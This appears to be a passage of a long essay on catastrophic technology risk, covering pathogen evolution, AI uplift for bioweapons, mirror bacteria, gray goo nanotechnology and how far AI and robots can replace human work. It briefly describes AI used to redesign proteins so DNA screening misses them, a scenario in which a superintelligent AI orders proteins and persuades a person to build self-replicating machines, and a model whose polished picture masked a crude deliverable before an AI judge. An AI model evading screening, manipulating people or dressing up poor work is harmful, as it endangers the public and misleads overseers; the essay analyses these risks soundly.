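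The exceptions are mostly species that had a small range or caught a disease that can survive without them. Two species of rat on Christmas Island probably died out from a parasite that ships' rats had brought. A skin fungus has wiped out more than 70 species of amphibian, because it persists in water and in more tolerant animals while the vulnerable species decline. Unlike the island rats, humans number eight billion and live on every continent.

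Brown and Duguid relied on a related argument, that a virus which kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, state it mathematically. The number of people whom one patient infects, in a population with no immunity, is roughly

*R*₀ = β / (γ + δ)

where β is the rate at which the patient infects others, γ is the rate of recovery and δ is the rate of death from the disease. If β is 0.4 a day, γ is 0.1 and nobody dies, each patient infects four others. If δ rises to 0.3, each patient infects only one, because most die before they can pass the disease on. A strain that killed more slowly would spread better and replace it.

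This reasoning doesn't show that diseases always become mild. A strain that makes more copies of itself may spread faster and do more damage, so evolution can favor an intermediate death rate. If patients die only after they have stopped infecting others, as with Covid-19, their deaths barely affect the spread of the disease. Smallpox became deadlier over the centuries, and HIV became more virulent in several countries.

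The argument is weaker still for an engineered disease. Natural selection favors strains that spread, while an attacker might care only about deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that no known disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although each has occurred in some disease. They see no law of nature that would stop biotechnologists from combining them. The disease would evolve after its release, but a milder strain might take over only after most of the deaths had occurred.

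The closest thing to a test comes from rabbits. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to get rid of the country's wild rabbits, and at first it killed almost every rabbit it infected. Milder strains then spread, the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, and Australia still has many rabbits. They survived without quarantine, medicine or knowledge of the disease. But the virus killed a very large share of them first, so their recovery offers little reassurance about what similar losses would do to a human society.

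### How much one person can do with knowledge

The record up to the mid-2010s gives little support to Joy's forecast of knowledge-enabled mass destruction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone. In that incident, the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction but killed people only with chemicals.

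States have done far more. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program that violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and it made agents that were harder to treat than natural ones. A weapon that could end humanity would also kill the people of the state that owned it, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make one.

Much of the work of engineering organisms has become easier since 2000. The price of made-to-order DNA has fallen from several dollars a letter to less than ten cents. Since 2012, the gene-editing method CRISPR has let ordinary laboratories make changes that used to require specialists. AI programs can design new proteins, and in 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. Such viruses might treat infections that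 antibiotics no longer cure. The AI's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

But a design on a computer still has to be made in a laboratory, and much laboratory work depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of this skill. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

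Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Forecasters had expected about 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people in the AI group lost confidence in AI's usefulness over the weeks.

This result offers limited reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every procedure. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder, because the organizers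 supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* illustrates how large an effect would matter with a case in which AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a complex pathogen and significantly helps with the other parts of an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The trial didn't find that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of novices to succeed, but it can't rule that out. For the core sequence, too, the top of the 95 percent range was 2.62 times the success rate without AI, which would mean about 17 percent of novices succeeding instead of 6.6 percent.

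The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns people with money and skills, not the novices whom Hong and colleagues studied. AI may therefore increase the danger from states and organized groups more than from Joy's lone individual, at least until machines can also do the laboratory work.

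### Mirror bacteria

The most serious recent warning about extinction concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), a paper by 38 researchers published in *Science* in December 2024, argued that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Immune systems detect and destroy microbes partly with molecules that fit the microbes' own as a glove fits a hand, and these might not fit a mirror bacterium's. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. The 300-page technical report published with the paper warns that such bacteria could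 spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction, according to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse).

If this is right, the usual reasons for expecting survivors don't apply. Unlike a human virus, mirror bacteria might live in soil and water, as the amphibian fungus does, and keep infecting people, crops and livestock. An island that closed its ports might still not keep them out forever.

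No laboratory has yet built even an ordinary living cell entirely from nonliving parts. Two of the 38 researchers wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years and quotes another of the 38, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, as saying that the timing depends on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. Katarzyna Adamala, who used to work toward mirror cells, was more confident. She said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list everything that still had to happen, and that none of it relied on a breakthrough that might never come.

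One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Supporters of the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, but nobody knows how well a mirror bacterium would grow on these outside a laboratory. Parts of the immune system might also work against mirror bacteria. The Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that research on the molecules should continue. The molecules could make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. Continuing this research is compatible with the main recommendation, because a mirror-image drug can't reproduce, but scientists still have to decide where the boundary lies between useful chemistry and building a cell.

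The evidence is indirect and will probably remain so, since the most informative experiment would require making the organism. The warning is still stronger than Joy's because it identifies a particular organism and a mechanism that other biologists can examine. Joy had complained that there was no profit in publicizing dangers, but these researchers warned against their own line of work at least a decade before it could succeed. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester in 2025 to discuss the findings, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Building a mirror bacterium would take a long and well-funded research program, so for now there are few people who would need to be persuaded not to try.

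### Estimates of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made several rough estimates of the risk of extinction from biological weapons and research. In one, they put the yearly chance that research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic at between 0.016 and 0.8 percent. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity, a figure they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. This gives a yearly extinction risk of between 16 and 800 in a billion. In another, they used the finding that a terrorist attack with ten times as many deaths is about a third as likely. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. The pattern comes from past attacks that killed thousands of people at most, so nobody knows whether it holds for attacks that large.

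Other estimates are expert opinions. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 2 percent for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at about 3 percent over a century, though *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* notes that his figure also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, experts on biological risk gave 1 percent by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 0.01 percent.

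| Estimate | Risk over roughly a century |
|---|---|
| Ord (includes outcomes short of extinction) | 1 in 30 |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 1 in 50 |
| Biological risk experts, 2022 | 1 in 100 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from terrorism | 1 in 7,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from laboratory research | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 |

The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest, so the table can't be used to choose a number. The tournament had very few experts on biological risk. Its estimates may be too high, because about 42 percent of all its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. The calculations from past events may be too low, because they leave out technology that did not exist when the events happened. All six estimates predate the warning about mirror bacteria.

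The forecasters disagreed less about whether an engineered pandemic would leave survivors, and both groups thought it very likely would. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's results to calculate the chance that such a pandemic, if it happened, would cause extinction. The chance was 0.2 percent based on the superforecasters' answers and 3.9 percent based on the experts'.

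### Whether defenses are keeping up

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about a disaster much smaller than extinction, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts expected compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models to bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent. Hong and colleagues' trial later led most forecasters to lower their estimates slightly, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

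Screening means that companies selling made-to-order DNA check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. Many already do this, mostly voluntarily, but a determined buyer needs only one company that doesn't. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognize them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The safeguards on AI models have a similar weakness, because a developer can block dangerous requests on its own servers but can't control a model that people have downloaded.

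Defenses that work after a release have improved more clearly. Laboratories can now look for unfamiliar viruses by reading all the genetic material in wastewater and airport samples, which was far too expensive in 2000. In 2020 scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first people outside trials received them 11 months later. Governments and vaccine developers now aim to shorten that wait to 100 days.

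If the number of cases doubled every week, with nothing to slow it, one case would become about 20,000 in 100 days, and everyone on Earth would be infected in less than eight months. If people kept apart enough that cases doubled every two weeks instead, there would be only about 140 after 100 days. A fast vaccine and early distancing would therefore work much better together than either would alone. Good masks, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect air also protect against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet.

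None of this would help much against mirror bacteria once they were established in soil, so preventing anyone from building them matters more than preparing for them. Defenses against human diseases are increasingly limited by money and organization. In August 2025, less than five years after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to develop.

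## Whether self-replicating nanomachines are possible and dangerous

Unlike an engineered virus, the assembler that Joy feared is still only a proposal. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed that an assembler's arm would instead carry a reactive molecule to an exact spot and press it against the workpiece until the two bonded, a process called mechanosynthesis. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the force of the arm would supply any extra energy the reaction needed. Drexler thought assemblers could build most useful things, including more assemblers.

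The machines in Eric Drexler's gray goo scenario need not be gray or gooey. They are tough artificial "bacteria" that can eat almost anything, and they might outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

### The arithmetic and what it leaves out

Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as the quickest bacteria. In ten hours, one replicator would become about 69 billion through 36 doublings. If the machines were mostly carbon, their total weight would be little more than a milligram after ten hours, about 90 tonnes after 20, and more than all life on Earth after 30. Drexler pointed out that they would run out of raw material long before they outweighed the planet.

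Other limits would apply much sooner. Shortly after Joy's essay appeared, Freitas (2000), then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Ecophagy means eating the environment.

The machines would need energy as well as material. Plants would provide both, since the plant matter on a typical square metre of land holds about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. But diamond, the usual building material in these designs, stores more energy than plants do, so the machines might run out of fuel before they had turned all the available carbon into more machines. They could not consume the planet itself, because ordinary rock has almost no usable energy.

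Self-replicating nanomachines would also need the right elements. Existing designs contain 4 to 8 percent sulfur, while living things contain about 0.2 percent, so collecting enough sulfur might make a replicator take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. A better design could probably use less sulfur.

Copying errors would also limit self-replication. Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator able to live off nature would have about 70 million atoms. If any misplaced atom ruined a copy, a machine that misplaced one atom in 100 million would make working copies about half the time. At an error rate of one in 10 million, fewer than one copy in 1,000 would work, and the population would die out unless each machine made more than 1,000 attempts. Designers could add spare parts to tolerate some errors, but the machine would then be larger and slower to copy.

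Living things would compete with the machines for food and grow back where the machines had fed. Freitas calculated that slow replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. They would also have to digest wood, leaves and flesh, whereas the fastest-growing bacteria can live on only a few kinds of food. But microbes probably couldn't eat a machine made of diamond, so it might have no natural predators.

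### Waste heat

Every chemical reaction that builds a machine gives off heat, and Freitas used this to estimate how fast gray goo could spread without being noticed. A planet radiates heat at a rate of

*P* = 4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴

where *R* is its radius, *T* its surface temperature, ε a measure of how well the surface radiates and σ a physical constant. Sunlight already supplies most of *P*. If the machines are to warm the Earth by no more than 4°C, they can add only about 10¹⁶ watts, which is still some 500 times as much power as humanity uses.

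Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release 100 million joules, a figure he took from Drexler's technical work. He concluded that replicators that warmed the Earth by about 4°C would need roughly 20 months to consume all life. Faster ones would run hotter, so satellites would detect them sooner.

His total for the heat, about 5 × 10²³ joules, seems too high, because he estimates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules. Machines with no other fuel could release that much in about four months at the same level of warming. People would still have time to notice them, but much less time to respond.

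The result also depends on how much heat the machines release. Drexler thought that releasing only a thousandth as much might be possible in theory. The last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without boiling the water around the replicators. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and plants are far less efficient.

Freitas considered other routes to the same disaster, and one is much less reassuring. Airborne machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could replicate using sunlight and air. They would be very hard to design, but a population that started from a single machine could block all sunlight in about two days. Present instruments could detect a 1 percent loss of sunlight, but the machines would block the rest only three and a half hours later. More sensitive dust monitors could give earlier warning. As a defense, Freitas proposed launching non-replicating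 machines from a million sites, with 88 kilograms at each, to drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about a day.

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario early enough for an effective defense. This is true only if people have already built the monitors and defensive machines, which would need nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. He therefore recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites, a long research program on defenses and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves.

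### Drexler and Smalley

All these calculations apply only if someone can build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody could. A chemical reaction involves the two atoms that bond and several others around them, and Smalley thought an assembler would have to control all of these at once. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too big for enough of them to fit (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

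Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote there that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need only their bonds to hold them in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

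Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wrote, it had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated this, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But he was right that Drexler needed a much wider range of reactions than enzymes provide.

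Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different molecules or a different target. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

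The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, treated Smalley's remarks on enzymes as a concession. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since he set them out in detail in 1992. Drexler did answer the fingers objection, but only experiments could settle how long Smalley's list was, and neither man had any to report. Drexler asked for an independent review, and in 2006 the US National Research Council published a report close to what he had requested. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems Drexler proposed could perform, or how fast and accurately, and it recommended experiments.

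In 2003, researchers in Osaka used only the mechanical force of a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. Stickiness therefore doesn't always prevent a tool from releasing an atom, but replacing an atom in a crystal is far simpler than building a machine.

### Factories that cannot escape

Even if assemblers are possible, manufacturers would have little reason to make them able to live in the wild, because foraging, digesting and moving would make them worse at manufacturing. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper in *Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that the useful machine would be a nanofactory, a box perhaps the size of a desktop appliance. Tiny tools fixed inside it would make small parts, and larger tools would join them. It could make the parts for another nanofactory, so production could still grow exponentially.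 But it couldn't move or evolve, and it would run on purified chemicals and supplied power.

Phoenix and Drexler concluded that gray goo would not happen by accident and that governments should prohibit anything resembling it. They worried more about weapons, which would be easier to build than gray goo and more attractive to investors. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* raises the same concern, that a very small factory could quickly produce new weapons in large numbers. A country with such factories could rearm quickly, and they would be harder for inspectors to detect than shipyards or missile plants.

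Many participants at a workshop described in *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), from the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The full report, which the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published in 2004, was more careful, finding no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. It directed regulators to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles already in production. This was sound advice about priorities, but the lack of evidence did not show that the machines were impossible.

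### Safeguards and the deliberate builder

Merkle proposed a further precaution for any replicators that people build. In his broadcast architecture, the machines store no plans and follow instructions sent from a central computer, for example as electrical signals or pulses of sound. If the broadcast stops, the machines stop copying themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. The design also makes each machine smaller and simpler and lets its owner switch it to a new product at once, so a manufacturer might choose it for commercial reasons. Another precaution is to make replicators depend on a "vitamin", an ingredient that does not occur in nature and that only people can supply.

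The Foresight Institute's guidelines, drawn up in 1999 and 2000, ban replicators that can survive in nature, a rule Kurzweil cited as an example of fine-grained relinquishment. They also suggest encrypting any plans a machine carries, so that one copying error would scramble all of them. A damaged machine would then stop working instead of passing on a mutation.

These measures protect well against accidents, but they would not stop someone who wanted to build gray goo. A deliberate builder could store the plans in the machine, leave out the need for the vitamin and ignore the guidelines. The main obstacle would be the difficulty of the design, which would shrink if nanofactories became common and engineers shared their designs.

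Freitas thought defenders would have advantages even then. They could stockpile machines that would not have to spend effort copying themselves, and breaking a complex machine is easier than building one. An attacker's best plan would be to multiply machines quietly in many places before destroying anything. He calculated that about 40 grams of hostile machines inside a human body could kill it in one second, whereas less than a milligram would take about 60 years. Defense would therefore depend on finding the machines while they were few. He imagined about 100 billion monitoring devices in each person, checking every cell once a day, which would do little to reassure anyone who shares Joy's distrust of shields.

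### The field in 2026

Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers by about 2020, but as of late 2026 nobody has built one, even one that can't copy itself. Work since his forecast gives little sign that the breakthrough is close. However, few groups have tried to build an assembler, and most public money for nanotechnology went to materials, electronics and medicine. The slow progress is therefore weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible than it would be after a large and determined effort.

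Scanning probe microscopes, which move a sharp tip across a surface, have come closest to Drexler's arm. In 2025 a team at Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, reported a processor with 11 quantum bits that used phosphorus atoms positioned in silicon with such a probe. That year CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, reported using molecules fixed to a surface to remove single hydrogen atoms from a probe's tip in a controlled way. This is real progress in mechanosynthesis, but at one atom a second, a probe would need more than two years to place the 70 million atoms of Freitas's simplest replicator, and no probe can yet place most of the kinds of atoms the replicator would contain.

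Researchers have made DNA structures that replicate. In 2017 a group at New York University reported flat rafts of folded DNA that served as templates for new rafts. The number of rafts nearly doubled with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and one pattern produced more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. In 2023 members of the same group described DNA robots about 100 nanometres across that pick up parts, align them and join them, and can copy themselves in this way. The copying cannot continue without the researchers, who have to supply ready-made DNA parts and control every cycle.

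Clusters of living cells can also assemble copies of themselves. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that swimming clusters of frog cells pushed loose cells in a dish into piles, which grew into new swimming clusters. The process usually stopped within two generations, but a computer search found a shape resembling Pac-Man that could keep it going for four. The cells themselves came from ordinary biology, and people had to provide fresh ones for each generation.

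All these systems depend on surroundings that people maintain, as Brown and Duguid predicted for the first artificial replicators. None feeds itself, and the two that copy themselves use parts that came from living things or DNA chemistry.

### Whether AI could shorten the path

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks a superintelligent AI could reach dangerous nanotechnology quickly. In a 2022 essay, he described an AI that orders proteins from a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds diamond-like "bacteria" that live on sunlight and air. These resemble the airborne machines Freitas analyzed in 2000.

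AI has removed one of the obstacles to building molecular machines. When Drexler proposed protein engineering as a route to them in 1981, nobody could design proteins reliably. In 2020 the program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, and AI has since helped researchers design new proteins, including working enzymes reported in 2025.

It has done much less about the others. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades, but no comparable collection of mechanosynthetic reactions exists. A system could instead calculate some reactions from the laws of physics, but exact calculations become impractically large for more than a few atoms, and researchers would still have to test the results of approximate ones. Even with good software, designers of the new enzymes had to make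 and test many candidates. AI could speed up such testing by running laboratories, but it would first need instruments that can perform the reactions.

Proteins also work mostly in water, so Smalley's objection applies to the next step, in which soft molecular machines in a liquid must build harder ones that work without liquid. Yudkowsky's story and the plan Drexler outlined in 2003 both require this step. No published experiment has shown a protein machine making a diamond-like part.

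## How close machines are to running the economy without people

The displacement Joy feared depends on whether machines can do everything people do, including making more machines. Machines built from ordinary parts would be enough, without assemblers or any other new kind of machine. By late 2026, AI had come much closer to doing all desk work than robots had to doing all manual work, and no group of machines could keep itself running without people.

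### Mental work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a system is more likely to fail than succeed. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, give the same tasks to the AI and fit a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which *p* is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and its earlier tables give an *h* of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, *h* was at least 16 hours.

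The last figure is a lower bound, because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the *February 2026 Progress Report* soon described even the larger set as nearly saturated. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. But a success rate of one half is too low for unattended work. If a job required five such tasks in a row and nobody caught the mistakes, the system would finish it correctly about 3 percent of the time.

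Examinations have become too easy for AI systems even faster. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Few people could solve any of these problems, but hardly any jobs require it.

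Tests on paid work are a better guide to displacement. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the AI's version of each project with the one a client paid a professional for. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

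The best system reached 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 15.8 percent in July 2026. On November 10, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 41.3 percent and the runner-up had 21.3 percent, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same scores. The record had doubled about every three months for a year. It can't double twice more, since the scale ends at 100, and the remaining projects are probably harder. Systems do best at sound effects, logos and reports, and worst at projects with many files that must be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side.

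These projects also leave out much of what makes up a job, such as conversations with the client and work that lasts for months. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

In an economy without people, machines would also have to check their own work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that was built to replace human judges and adjusted until it agreed with them about older AI models. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed about 6 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive AI-generated picture of the room. To notice that the 3D model was worse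 than the picture, a judge had to open it in design software and inspect its geometry, which is the kind of work AI does badly. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, which suggests that AI can compare the quality of work but can't yet reliably decide whether it is good enough.

The same researchers found that METR's method doesn't carry over to freelance work, where models were no less likely to succeed on projects that take people longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly. A 16-hour horizon therefore applies to software tasks and doesn't mean that a machine can do any job that takes a person 16 hours.

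AI developers are also automating their own research, which could speed up the automation of other work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. The same month, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 to be much less capable than its human researchers and engineers, and METR's outside tests were consistent with that. Both findings can be true if Claude mainly leads the more routine projects.

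The wider economy has changed less than AI's test scores. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May, seven showed no evidence of it. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, could explain this just as well as a lack of ability.

### Physical work

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to match adults on an intelligence test or at checkers, but could hardly give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the human senses and muscles had been refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought had evolved for only a very short time. Picking up a cup feels easy because we are unaware of the difficult processing it requires.

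Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, treats the paradox as a difference in cost. In his model, people keep doing part of an essential physical task if

α*L* > *Q*

where *L* is the amount of human work the task needs, α the compute required to replace one unit of that work and *Q* the most compute the economy will ever have. He also considers tasks for which α is infinite, so that no amount of compute would be enough. But people do all these tasks with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so it is hard to see what could make the cost infinite. If it is merely large, *Q* may eventually exceed it.

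A shortage of data probably explains more of the delay than a shortage of computing power. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a similar record of how hands move and how hard they press. Developers of robot models therefore usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into joint movements. Some robots also practise by trial and error. Simulated practice works well for walking, but simulators don't accurately model cloth, cables and other things that bend or slip. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is roughly how long a two-year-old has been awake.

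Robots' test scores are improving from a low base. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which tests robots on 50 simulated household chores, the winning entry scored 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished chores. General AI models may now help robots too. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 can control real robots on tasks it was never trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. The model also outperformed most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot. If this holds up, progress in AI for mental work could directly improve robots. But the evidence comes from the developer, and simulated robots don't wear out or damage customers' property.

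Sustained work is a harder test than a demonstration. One of the longest trials of a humanoid robot took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026), robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts there in 1,250 hours over 11 months. They averaged about one part every 50 seconds and 26 hours a week, which is less than one full-time job. These averages probably include waiting for the line, so they don't show how the robots' speed compares with a person's. Figure says its target was to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift. At exactly 99 percent, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts. Figure also says the forearm was the part of the robot that failed most often.

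Driving is the clearest case of a robot doing better than people at sustained physical work. Researchers at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar trips. This is also a company's own study, though it covers far more operation than any trial of humanoid robots. Driving also requires avoiding contact with things, whereas plumbers and nurses have to use their hands all day. And people still clean and repair the cars and send them guidance remotely when they get stuck.

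*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
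| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has kept growing, but estimates of how fast differ. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, put shipments in the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reported that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, or 97 percent of the world total. Neither figure measures how much work the robots do. Denain and Rivière think most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work. Liao describes those in Chinese factories as working on trial lines.

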